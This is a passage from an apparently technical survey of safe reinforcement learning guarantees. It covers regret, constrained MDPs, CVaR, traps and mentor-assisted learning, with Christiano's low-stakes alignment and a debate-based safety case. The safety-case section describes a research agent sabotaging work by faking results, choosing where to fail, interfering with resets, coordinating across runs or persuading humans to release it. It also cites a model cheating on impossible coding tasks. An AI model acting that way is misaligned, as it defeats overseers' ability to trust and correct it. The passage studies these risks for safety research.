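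A larger penalty may still make a given learner more careful. The calculation covers only what the theorem guarantees, and actual behaviour depends on the algorithm and the environment. A larger penalty can also change which policy is best.

### Catastrophes that the best policy accepts

Write the expected return of a policy as ordinary reward minus the expected cost of catastrophes:

$$\rho^\pi = u(\pi) - M\,q(\pi),$$

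where $u(\pi)$ is the expected ordinary reward and $q(\pi)$ the probability of a catastrophe. The gap then has two parts,

$$\Delta_k = \big[u(\pi^\star)-u(\pi_k)\big] + M\big[q(\pi_k)-q(\pi^\star)\big].$$

The gap includes only the difference in catastrophe risk between the agent's policy and the best policy. Every comparison with the best policy therefore leaves out that policy's own risk, $q(\pi^\star)$.

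Suppose there are only two policies. A safe policy earns 9.8 in every episode. A bold policy earns 10, except that on average once in a hundred episodes a catastrophe reduces the reward to 0. Its expected return is therefore 9.9, which makes it optimal. A learner that always plays the bold policy has no regret and no bad episodes at any level, yet it causes about 10,000 catastrophes in a million episodes. A learner that always plays the safe policy causes none, but it does worse on every measure so far, with a regret of 100,000 and a million bad episodes at level 0.05.

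Here a larger penalty does help, because the safe policy becomes optimal once $M$ exceeds 20. At exactly 20 both policies are optimal, and a learner may play either one forever without regret. At 20.1 the safe policy is better by only 0.001 per episode. A learner that always plays the bold policy has a regret of 1,000 after a million episodes but causes 10,000 catastrophes.

The last case shows that regret divided by $M$, or $R(T)/M$, doesn't always bound the number of catastrophes. The ratio is about 50, but the actual number is 200 times larger because the extra ordinary reward almost offsets the loss from the catastrophes. The bound holds when a risky policy earns no more ordinary reward than the best one.

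In other environments no penalty can remove the risk. If every available drug kills at least one patient in 10,000, even the best learner causes at least 100 deaths per million patients on average, and none of them adds to its regret. To limit the deaths, the designer has to constrain their probability separately.

### When the total is what matters

These objections matter less if no small number of decisions can do much harm. Serious damage then builds up only over many decisions, so a limit on the total is the right one. In 2021 the researcher Paul Christiano used this idea to define low-stakes alignment, a simpler version of AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend).

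Christiano considers a situation low-stakes if any small number of decisions matters very little. AI systems must therefore be unable to corrupt their own training quickly or to seize resources from humans. If they start to behave badly in a new situation, people can collect data and retrain them before anything irreversible happens. The target is for the AI to achieve a total utility within

$$O(\rho k\sqrt{T})$$

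of what an aligned model would achieve, where $O$ means "up to a constant factor". (The symbols have their own meanings in this formula, and $T$ counts decisions.) Here $\rho$ is the most by which one decision can change expected utility if the AI makes only aligned decisions afterwards. The latency $k$ is the number of decisions before the AI can learn from the outcome of an earlier one. The product $\rho k$ is therefore the damage that AI systems can do before retraining.

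Suppose new data takes 100 decisions to take effect. If we ignore constants, the target after a million decisions is $100{,}000\rho$, which is 10% of the largest possible loss over those decisions. After a hundred million decisions, the target is 1% of the largest possible loss.

Christiano starts from a run in which every decision is aligned and replaces those decisions, in order, with the AI's actual ones. The loss from each replacement is the difference between an aligned decision and the actual one, given aligned behaviour afterwards. The total loss is the sum of these differences, which is a form of regret. Suppose the AI trains on an accurate estimate of each difference by stochastic gradient descent, a method that changes the model slightly after each example. By a standard theorem, the sum then stays within the target if the loss function is convex, meaning roughly bowl-shaped, so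 that training can't get stuck at a point that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall.

The theorem doesn't apply to neural networks because their losses aren't convex. Christiano expects something similar to hold anyway. If gradient descent can't find the best model, that should limit both aligned and unaligned models, so the fair comparison is with the best model that training can find. He knew of no experiments that clearly contradicted this, but his argument isn't a proof.

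The low-stakes setting avoids the problem with penalties by making an assumption about the environment. In the scaling argument, the worst policy is certain to cause a catastrophe, so raising the penalty raises the maximum loss per episode by the same amount. Christiano instead assumes that $\rho k$ is small compared with everything at stake. Because $\rho$ refers to expected utility, a decision with a one-in-100-million chance of losing everything could still count as low-stakes. But if no decision is worse than that, and new data take effect after 100 decisions, meeting the target over a million decisions keeps the chance of losing everything to about one in a thousand, again ignoring constants.

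Christiano allows that low-stakes situations can still be dangerous. Even if safeguards forced every large change to happen in thousands of small steps, the situation could still deteriorate if humans understood none of them. No one can calculate the true utility differences either, because the effects of some decisions become clear only years later. He regards catastrophes as the other half of the alignment problem, one that researchers don't yet know quite how to define.

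One commenter on the proposal didn't expect the assumption to hold in practice but valued it as a way to isolate an easier problem. Another asked whether it might favour training methods that raise the stakes. Christiano says an algorithm that creates its own high stakes can't take advantage of the assumption, although he concedes that his definition of utility depends partly on the training procedure.

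### Safety cases that count errors

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular use. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one that relies on low stakes. It considers an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by faking results. In training, two AI systems debate a question and receive rewards based on which one a simulated human judge decides is right, in the hope that honest answers will win.

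The argument has four parts. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game well. Playing well means making mistakes in at most a small fraction $\varepsilon'$ of cases. Continued training keeps the error rate low during deployment. Finally, the agent can't cause an unacceptable outcome with so few errors.

To support the last claim, Buhl and colleagues restrict what the agent can do. It works in an offline datacentre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends out something like a research paper. The paper goes through several debates as a separate check, and the developers use it only if it passes all of them. They reset the datacentre after each run.

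Nobody knows which errors the training signal misses, so Buhl and colleagues treat each remaining error as if it had the worst possible outcome. Safety then depends on whether the agent can take $Z$ bad actions in a single run, where $Z$ is the number that successful sabotage would require.

They also give a version in terms of regret. With an error rate of $\varepsilon'$ (a share of cases here, not a level of gap), the bound becomes

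$$O(\rho k\sqrt{T} + \rho\varepsilon' T).$$

The second term grows in proportion to $T$, so the average loss per decision needn't fall to zero. With a latency of 100 decisions and an error rate of 0.1%, the second term overtakes the first after ten billion decisions if the constants are equal. Longer training in deployment doesn't remove it, because it comes from errors that the training signal fails to correct.

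The error rate is an average, so it doesn't show how errors are spread across runs. Suppose a run consists of 10,000 actions, the error rate is 0.1%, and sabotage takes 30 bad actions in one run. The expected number of errors per run is 10. If errors occur independently, the chance of 30 or more in a run is about one in four million. But the average would be the same if every third run had 30 errors and the others had none. If a single bad action were enough, even independent errors would cause harm in almost every run.

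Buhl and colleagues propose supporting this step by calculating the expected number of bad actions from the error rate, the number of actions and $Z$. As the example shows, an expected number isn't enough without an assumption about how errors cluster. They state that runs must be isolated from one another, because otherwise errors could accumulate. With ten errors per run, three runs would reach 30. They also mention that the agent might interfere with the reset, or that separate runs might coordinate without communicating because they come from the same underlying system.

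The UK government's AI Security Institute, where Buhl and her co-authors work, says in its alignment research agenda that standard learning theory treats failures as randomly distributed, but that in the worst case for safety, an advanced model can choose where to fail. Calculations that assume independent errors don't cover that case.

Errors may also cluster without any intent to cause harm. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that AI agents doing safety research could make correlated errors because they share weights, data and training processes. These may be the errors human reviewers are least likely to catch. The error rate also depends on the task. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests in which Claude Opus 4.7, by default, tried to cheat 45% of the time on impossible coding tasks. A low average over all tasks could therefore hide a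 high rate on the hardest ones.

One critic of the forum version of *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* thought that guaranteeing the agent isn't hiding strategies that would earn a high reward was almost as hard as alignment itself. Another expected the debaters, the simulated judge, or all of them together to persuade a human to let them out, which would be a single high-stakes event. A co-author replied that the low-stakes part of the argument was the weakest, especially because the deployment restrictions might not hold, but was more optimistic that there would be a period when other safeguards could deal with this.

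Buhl and colleagues accept that stakes probably won't be low for the most dangerous superhuman systems. For high-stakes uses, they suggest applying a similar kind of training to candidate actions before the agent takes any of them. They also consider it plausible that human judges make fewer mistakes about severe errors, so that the errors left uncorrected are inconsequential. Neither an error rate nor a count of errors can establish this, because neither measures severity. AISI's *Learning Theory*, a list of open research problems, notes that training during deployment gives only an average-case regret bound and that single errors could still occur. AISI knows of no prior work on how to bound the severity of a failure, which could range from a typo in a discharge note to a hundredfold overdose.

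## Which guarantees limit severe or irreversible harm separately?

Regret and counts of bad episodes are both based on expected return, so a guarantee about severe harm has to use a different measure. Theorists have tried setting a separate limit on harm, scoring a policy by its worst outcomes, and limiting the total probability that anything irreparable happens.

### A separate budget for harm

A constrained Markov decision process has a cost signal as well as a reward signal. Write $C(\pi)$ for the expected total cost of policy $\pi$ in an episode. The agent's task is then

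$$\max_\pi\ \rho^\pi \quad\text{subject to}\quad C(\pi)\le\alpha,$$

where the designer chooses $\alpha$. If the cost is 1 when a catastrophe happens and 0 otherwise, $C(\pi)$ is the probability of a catastrophe, and nobody has to decide how many units of reward a catastrophe is worth.

The agent doesn't know the environment in advance, so it will exceed the limit in some episodes while it learns. Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, distinguish two ways of adding up the excess:

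$$V(T)=\sum_{k=1}^{T}\big(C(\pi_k)-\alpha\big),\qquad V_+(T)=\sum_{k=1}^{T}\big[C(\pi_k)-\alpha\big]_+,$$

where $[x]_+$ is $x$ if $x$ is positive and 0 otherwise. The first sum is the weak violation and the second the strong violation.

Take the safe policy from the previous section, which always earns 9.8, and the bold one, which earns 9.9 on average but causes a catastrophe in 1% of episodes. With $\alpha=0.005$, the best permitted policy tosses a fair coin at the start of each episode to choose between them, and earns 9.85. (Constrained problems may have no optimal policy without such randomness.) Over a million episodes:

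| Learner | Weak violation | Strong violation | Expected catastrophes |
|---|---|---|---|
| tosses a coin in every episode | 0 | 0 | 5,000 |
| alternates between bold and safe | 0 | 2,500 | 5,000 |
| bold for the first half million, then safe | 0 | 2,500 | 5,000 |
| always bold | 5,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |

Under the weak measure, half a million safe episodes cancel half a million episodes at twice the permitted risk, even if all the unsafe ones come first. The strong measure doesn't allow this cancellation. The expected number of catastrophes equals $\alpha T$ plus the weak violation, so it is the same in the first three rows. The weak measure is therefore enough for someone who cares only about the expected total. The strong measure matters when each episode is a different patient, because extra safety for one patient doesn't help another.

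The forbidden bold policy earns 0.05 more reward than the best permitted policy, so its gap is negative. If regret summed every gap, a learner could use episodes of the bold policy to cancel the regret from poor episodes. Strong regret prevents this for reward too, by adding up only the positive gaps.

Efroni and colleagues analyse two families of algorithms. The first uses linear programming to find the best policy for the most favourable constrained problem that fits the data. Its strong regret and strong violation both grow as $\sqrt{T}$. The second family, called primal-dual, needs less computation. It plans as usual for the reward minus $\lambda$ times the cost, then raises the weight $\lambda$ if the policy exceeded the cost limit and lowers it otherwise. In the example, the agent prefers the bold policy when $\lambda$ is below 10 and the safe one when $\lambda$ is above 10. As $\lambda$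 hovers around 10, the agent switches between them, so the average cost meets the limit but about half the episodes are unsafe. For primal-dual methods, Efroni and colleagues could bound only the weak versions of regret and violation.

Some recent work still uses the weak measure. For example, *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) sums the excess over all episodes and only then replaces a negative total with zero.

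### An algorithm whose violations stop

Zuo, Wang and He (2026), in *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs*, present FlexDOME, a primal-dual algorithm whose bound on strong violation hardly grows with $T$, and compare it with five earlier algorithms. The rates below leave out logarithms and all factors that don't depend on $T$. The last column shows whether the theory covers the latest policy or only an average of past ones.

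| Algorithm | Strong regret | Strong violation | Violation rate at $T=10^6$ | Covers the latest policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OptAug-CMDP (must know a safe policy) | $\sqrt{T}$ | $\sqrt{T}$ | 1,000 | no |
| CPD-PO and OMDPD | $\sqrt{T}$ | $\sqrt{T}$ | 1,000 | no |
| RPD-OE | $T^{0.93}$ | $T^{0.93}$ | 380,000 | yes |
| UOpt-RPGPD | $T^{6/7}$ | $T^{6/7}$ | 139,000 | yes |
| FlexDOME | $T^{5/6}$ | near-constant | doesn't grow | yes |

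Zuo and colleagues credit an earlier algorithm with near-constant strong violation, but that algorithm has only a weak regret bound and no guarantee for the latest policy.

FlexDOME changes the primal-dual method in two ways. It adds terms that damp the oscillation of the policy and the price, and it makes the agent plan for a stricter limit, $\alpha-m_k$, with a safety margin $m_k$ that shrinks over time. Write $e_k$ for the combined error in episode $k$ from imperfect estimates, unfinished optimisation and the damping. Then, roughly,

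$$\text{violation}_k \le [\,e_k-m_k\,]_+,\qquad \text{reward gap}_k \le e_k+\frac{H}{\xi}\,m_k.$$

Here $\xi$ is the Slater gap, the distance by which the safest policy stays within the limit. The errors shrink like $k^{-1/6}$, up to logarithms. If the margin shrinks at the same rate but with a larger constant, it exceeds the error from some episode onwards, and the violations then stop. The agent earns less reward as a result, because the margins add up to about $\tfrac65T^{5/6}$.

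The "constant" is enormous because the proof allows the worst possible violation in every episode until the margin falls below half the Slater gap. The experiments use environments with 20 states, five actions, five steps and one constraint, with $\delta=0.1$. At this size, the formula gives about $2\times10^{27}$ episodes of worst-case violation, even with the most favourable Slater gap the set-up permits (2.5).

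At the end of the 80,000-episode experiments, the prescribed margin is still about 4,900, on a scale from 0 to 5. Zuo and colleagues therefore multiplied it by $10^{-5}$ and reduced the exploration bonuses by a factor of a thousand. With these changes, FlexDOME kept the violation near zero in individual episodes, while UOpt-RPGPD and a standard primal-dual method oscillated and kept accumulating violations. FlexDOME had slightly more reward regret than UOpt-RPGPD when the limit was fixed. Without the damping terms, FlexDOME also oscillated. The results, averaged over five random seeds, are good evidence that a margin combined with damping works on small problems, but the theorem doesn't cover the modified version used in the experiments.

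### Guarantees for the policy after training

A separate theorem shows that after on the order of $\varepsilon^{-4}\log(1/\varepsilon)$ updates, FlexDOME's latest policy loses at most about $\varepsilon$ in reward and doesn't exceed the limit. But the proof assumes that the agent already knows the environment.

*Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* bounds the reward gap and constraint violation of a learning agent's final policy. In a finite environment, both are of order $\varepsilon$ after about $\varepsilon^{-6}$ episodes, compared with $\varepsilon^{-14}$ in the earlier analysis of RPD-OE. This rate requires the agent to reuse all its past data. If it instead collects a fresh batch for every update, it needs about $\varepsilon^{-10}$ episodes. The theorem also covers large environments described by a limited number of features.

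The other factors again make the required number of episodes very large. For the running example with one constraint, a Slater gap of 1 and $\varepsilon=0.5$, it is about $8\times10^{22}$ before constants and logarithms. In a small simulated problem with 15,000 policy updates, damping made the latest policy much steadier, as it did for FlexDOME. The theorem is the constrained counterpart of policy identification. It covers only the policy at the end of training, so it doesn't limit the number of unsafe episodes before then.

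### From violation to unsafe episodes

Strong violation converts into a count in the same way as regret. At most $V_+(T)/\varepsilon$ of the first $T$ episodes have an expected cost above $\alpha+\varepsilon$. With a $\sqrt{T}$ bound on $V_+(T)$, this limit keeps growing with $T$. If $V_+(T)$ never exceeds a constant $B$, then for every $\varepsilon>0$ at most $B/\varepsilon$ episodes have an expected cost above $\alpha+\varepsilon$, even in an unlimited run.

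A constant bound on the total excess doesn't alone cap the number of episodes that exceed the limit even slightly. If the excess in episode $k$ is $1/k^2$, the total stays below 1.65, yet every episode is unsafe. Ruling this out requires an argument that the violations stop, like the one for FlexDOME.

The constraint still limits only the expected cost. With $\alpha=0.001$, a learner can cause about 1,000 catastrophes in a million episodes without violating it. If the cost signal also includes minor harms, a common rash and a rare death can again have the same expected cost, so the designer needs a separate constraint for the catastrophe.

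With $\alpha=0$, no episode can be safer than the limit, so weak and strong violation both equal the expected number of catastrophes. The clinic wants a constant bound on that number, but FlexDOME's theorem doesn't apply, because no policy can stay strictly within the limit and the Slater gap $\xi$ is therefore zero. For a small positive $\alpha$, the gap is at most $\alpha$, and by the theorem's formula the initial period without protection grows roughly as $1/\xi^9$.

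### Judging a policy by its worst outcomes

Bongole and colleagues average the regret of the worst runs. One can also apply the same measure, conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), to the return of a single episode. It is then the average return in the worst share $q$ of the episodes that a policy would produce. Wang, Kallus and Sun (2023), in *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR*, use the definition

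$$\text{CVaR}_q(X)=\max_b\Big\{b-\frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(b-X)^+\big]\Big\},$$

where $X$ is the return and $(b-X)^+$ is the amount by which it falls short of $b$. The best $b$ is the return that separates the worst share $q$ from the rest.

CVaR can tell the mild policy of the previous section, which always earns 9.99, from the risky one, which earns 10 except for a catastrophe once in a thousand episodes:

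| Average over | Mild policy | Risky policy |
|---|---|---|
| all episodes | 9.99 | 9.99 |
| the worst 1% | 9.99 | 9 |
| the worst 0.1% | 9.99 | 0 |

An agent that maximises CVaR has to remember what it has already earned, because that determines whether the episode can still end badly. Wang and colleagues therefore add a budget to the state, which starts at $b$ and has each reward subtracted from it. Their algorithm, CVaR-UCBVI, plans backwards like UCBVI, but it finds the policy with the smallest expected shortfall for each starting budget and then picks the best starting budget.

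Regret is now the sum of the differences in CVaR between the best policy and the policies the agent plays. *Regret Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gave the first bounds for this objective, with the usual $\sqrt{T}$ growth. Wang and colleagues improved them by a factor of $S\sqrt{H}$, which is about 32 in the running example. On a scale where returns lie between 0 and $H$, and without constants and logarithms, their results are

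$$\underbrace{H\sqrt{\frac{SAT}{q}}}_{\text{lower bound}}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\underbrace{\frac{H\sqrt{SAT}}{q}}_{\text{upper bound in general}}.$$

The lower bound grows as $q$ shrinks because only a share $q$ of the data carries information about the tail. Suppose one action fails with probability $q$ and another with probability $q-\eta$. A failure earns 0 and a success earns 1. The worst share $q$ of the first action's outcomes is all failures, so its CVaR is 0. The second action's CVaR is $\eta/q$. Detecting a difference of $\eta$ between such small probabilities takes about $q/\eta^2$ tries, so detecting a CVaR gap of $g=\eta/q$ takes about $1/(qg^2)$ tries, compared with $1/g^2$ for an ordinary gap.

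For a million episodes of the running example, in which regret can't exceed 10 million, the rates are:

| Worst share $q$ | Lower bound | General upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (ordinary regret) | 71,000 | 71,000 |
| 5% | 316,000 | 1.4 million |
| 0.1% | 2.2 million | 71 million |

The general upper bound at $q=0.001$ falls below the maximum only after 50 million episodes. Wang and colleagues match the lower bound if every policy's return has a continuous distribution whose density never gets too small. A return that is always either 0 or 10 violates this assumption. *Continuity-Free Near-Minimax Leading-Order Regret for CVaR-UCBVI* removes the assumption for the leading term, according to its title.

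### What CVaR regret permits

CVaR regret still grows as $\sqrt{T}$, so the number of episodes it permits with a CVaR gap above any fixed level also grows. A short calculation gives the number of catastrophes. Suppose the best policy always earns $M$, and the policy of episode $k$ earns $M$ except for a catastrophe with probability $p_k$, which leaves nothing. Its CVaR gap is $M\min\{p_k/q,1\}$. If $R_q(T)$ is the CVaR regret, then

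$$\sum_{k=1}^{T}\min\{p_k,q\}=\frac{q\,R_q(T)}{M}.$$

As long as no policy's risk exceeds $q$, the left side is the expected number of catastrophes. With $q=0.001$, $M=H=10$ and a million episodes, the better rate permits about 224 catastrophes. The general bound permits about 7,100, which is no better than the best rate for ordinary regret. Both numbers are ten times as high after a hundred million episodes.

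CVaR regret fails to distinguish between policies whose risk of catastrophe is above $q$, because their CVaR is already zero and can't fall further. At $q=0.001$, a policy that causes a catastrophe once in a thousand episodes has the same gap as one that causes it every time. The better rate therefore permits catastrophe to be certain in about 224,000 of the first million episodes, compared with 7,100 under ordinary regret of the best order.

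Choosing $q$ involves a trade-off. If a catastrophe has a probability of one in a million, it lowers the average of the worst 1% of returns only from 10 to 9.999. It has a large effect only when $q$ is close to one in a million, but then even the better rate guarantees nothing before 50 million episodes. Like ordinary regret, CVaR regret also does not account for the risk of the best available policy. If every drug kills at least one patient in 10,000 and a death gives a return of zero, all drugs have a CVaR of zero at $q=0.0001$, so the agent has no regret whichever drug it chooses.

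### Traps

All these results assume resets, meaning that each episode starts normally whatever happened in the one before. The assumption holds if a patient dies and the next episode begins with a new patient, but it fails if a robot destroys itself, because there is no next episode.

UCRL2 works without resets, but its theory assumes that the agent can get from every state to every other, so it can always recover from a mistake. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates what goes wrong otherwise with the "Heaven or Hell" problem. In the first step, one action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and an agent without further information can only guess which is which.

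Some measures understate the harm of a wrong guess. The PAC-MDP count of Strehl and colleagues compares the agent's policy with the best policy from the agent's current state. An agent that goes to Hell makes one mistake. After that, all actions are equally bad, so every action counts as optimal and the count stays at one however long the run lasts. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues make the same criticism of versions of regret that evaluate the best policy on the agent's own sequence of states.

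One way around the problem is to make catastrophes harmless during training. *Online Learning 2*, a forum post on an idea from the researcher Jessica Taylor, lets a learner try dangerous actions in an exploration phase, where catastrophes are simulated or human overseers assess what would have happened. The learner then commits to one action for deployment. An action's payoff is its reward minus the ratio of its catastrophe risk to a very small risk tolerance, so payoffs have a huge range. The number of tries a standard bandit algorithm would need grows with the square of that range.

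Taylor proposes drawing the training situations from a guess about where catastrophes are likely. The number of tries then depends on the quality of the guess rather than the risk tolerance. Taylor concedes that it may be very hard to find a guess that is good enough for every action, and that the method fails if the AI can escape from the simulation. Like policy identification, the method doesn't limit catastrophes during exploration.

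### Bounding the total chance of catastrophe

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, count the risk that the agent takes while learning. In each of $T$ rounds the agent sees an input $x_t$ and takes an action $y_t$. The payoff $\mu_t(x_t,y_t)$ is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened before. The probability of surviving the whole run is therefore the product of the payoffs. The agent can ask a mentor, who follows a fixed policy $\pi^m$ and shows what to do for the current input. Regret is the difference in survival probability:

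$$R_T=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t\big(x_t,\pi^m(x_t)\big)-\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,y_t).$$

Plaut, Zhu and Russell require expected regret to tend to zero as the number of rounds $T$ grows, which they call subconstant regret. Ordinary regret bounds are much weaker. A $\sqrt{T}$ bound allows an average risk of catastrophe of $1/\sqrt{T}$ per round. Over a million rounds, these risks add up to 1,000, and the probability of avoiding catastrophe throughout is about $e^{-1000}$. To keep the total risk below 1% over the same million rounds, the average risk per round has to be below one in 100 million.

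Subconstant regret describes how total regret shrinks across runs of increasing planned length, since risk that an agent has already taken can't disappear later in the same run. A user who plans a longer run has to set the algorithm's parameters more cautiously from the start, much like choosing $\delta=1/T$ for a run of known length $T$.

The agent never observes the payoffs, because in practice it could see only whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was. It learns entirely from the mentor. For the agent to become self-sufficient, the fraction of rounds in which it asks the mentor for help must also tend to zero.

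Advice about one input is useful for another only if similar inputs call for similar actions. Plaut, Zhu and Russell assume what they call local generalization: for some constant $L$ and all inputs $x$ and $x'$,

$$\big|\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x))-\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x'))\big|\le L\,\|x-x'\|.$$

If the action the mentor took for $x'$ was safe, it is nearly as safe for a nearby $x$. In the 2025 paper's example, a 3 mm and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray probably carry similar cancer risks. If the risk did jump at 3 mm, the description of the inputs would have to place the two spots far apart.

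### Why a mentor isn't enough

Even with a mentor and local generalization, avoiding catastrophe is impossible in general. Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that if the share of rounds in which the agent asks the mentor a question tends to zero, the worst-case expected regret tends to 1. In that worst case, the agent almost certainly causes a catastrophe, although the mentor never would.

The proof divides the inputs between 0 and 1 into $f$ equal sections. In each section, one of two actions carries no risk, and the other carries a risk that rises from zero at the edges to $L/(2f)$ in the middle. Because both actions are safe at the edges, the safe action can change from section to section without breaking local generalization, so advice about one section doesn't help identify the safe action in the next.

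Suppose $L=1$ and the agent asks 1,000 questions in a million rounds with random inputs. With 10,000 sections, at least 9,000 never get a question, and in those the agent can only guess. It takes the wrong action in about 450,000 rounds at an average risk of one in 40,000. These risks add up to about 11, so the probability of survival is about one in 77,000. If there were as many sections as rounds, each wrong action would carry so little risk that the agent would survive with a probability of at least 60%.

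### When asking for help works

The construction needs mentor policies that become increasingly complex as $T$ grows. The positive result excludes this by assuming that the agent knows a class of policies that contains the mentor's and is simple enough to learn in the ordinary setting, where there are no catastrophes. One sufficient condition is a finite Littlestone dimension $d$. This is the number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best possible learner if the learner sees the right answer after every round and some policy in the class is always right. A weaker condition, finite VC dimension, is enough if the inputs are random and not too concentrated on a few values.

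The algorithm uses Hedge, a standard online learning method, to assign a weight to each policy in a finite set that approximates the class. In a small random share of rounds, the agent asks the mentor, and Hedge lowers the weights of the policies that disagree with the answer. This keeps the number of wrong actions small. Before acting, the agent also checks whether the mentor has already chosen the same action for an input within distance $r$ of the current one. If not, it asks the mentor. By local generalization, a wrong action taken without asking adds at most $Lr$ to the risk.

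With inputs that have a single dimension, the theorem's parameters give about $T^{1/3}$ wrong actions and a distance of $T^{-2/3}$. If one ignores constants and logarithms and takes $L=d=1$, the numbers are:

| Rounds | Wrong actions | Extra risk per wrong action | Total extra risk | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10^6$ | 100 | $10^{-4}$ | 1% | 100,000 |
| $10^9$ | 1,000 | $10^{-6}$ | 0.1% | 32 million |

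The number of mistakes grows, as it does under a regret bound, but total harm shrinks because the danger of each mistake falls faster than the number of mistakes rises.

In $n$ dimensions, the total extra risk shrinks only as $T^{-1/(2n+1)}$, and the number of questions grows as $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$. With ten dimensions and a million rounds, the agent asks in about 72% of rounds, and the bound on risk, including the logarithm, is above 1. The bound falls below 1% after about $10^{91}$ rounds.

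The guarantee is also limited by the mentor's own safety. A mentor with a one-in-a-million risk of catastrophe in every round has a 37% chance of surviving a million rounds, and an agent with zero regret is no more likely to survive.

### Learning where some steps can't be undone

Most applications have goals besides survival. Plaut, Zhu and Russell left open whether an agent can also earn a high reward in an environment with traps and no resets while asking questions in a share of rounds that tends to zero. The 2025 paper proves that it can. It defines regret as the mentor's expected total reward minus the agent's when each starts from the same state and acts for $T$ steps. If the mentor goes to Heaven and the agent to Hell, the agent's regret is $T-1$, so this measure does include the loss from the trap.

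The proof converts the bound on catastrophe risk into a bound on reward. Treat as "risk" the amount by which the agent's action changes the probabilities of the next state, compared with the mentor's action. If these changes add up to at most $r$ over the run, the probability of being in any given set of states differs by at most $r$ between the agent and the mentor. Such a difference costs at most $r$ per step, so

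$$\text{regret}\le(T+1)\,r,$$

where the extra $r$ covers reward that the agent loses directly through its own actions. Since $r$ tends to zero, regret grows more slowly than $T$. Both regret and the number of questions are of order $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$, again up to logarithms and factors that don't depend on $T$. The algorithm is almost the same as before and needs no information about the rewards.

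For a million steps and one dimension, the bound gives a regret of about 32,000 and the same number of questions. A chance of about 3% of falling into a trap at the start would account for all of this regret, so the bound allows a small but not negligible risk. With ten dimensions, both numbers are about 534,000, more than half of the maximum of one million.

Earlier results on reward when an agent has a mentor and the environment contains traps (Maillard and colleagues, 2019; Kosoy, 2019) cover only finite numbers of states, so in a long enough run the agent can ask the mentor about every state once. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues allow infinitely many states, but say that their algorithm isn't ready for practical use. It needs a perfect measure of how unfamiliar a situation is, complete information about the current state, a known class of mentor policies and a lot of computation.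 Starting with recorded data could considerably reduce the number of questions the agent asks.

Without a mentor, an agent facing the Heaven or Hell problem can still only guess. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues suggest that an agent might learn caution from bad but survivable experiences, as someone who has had serious food poisoning becomes more careful about food. Their current model doesn't capture this kind of learning.
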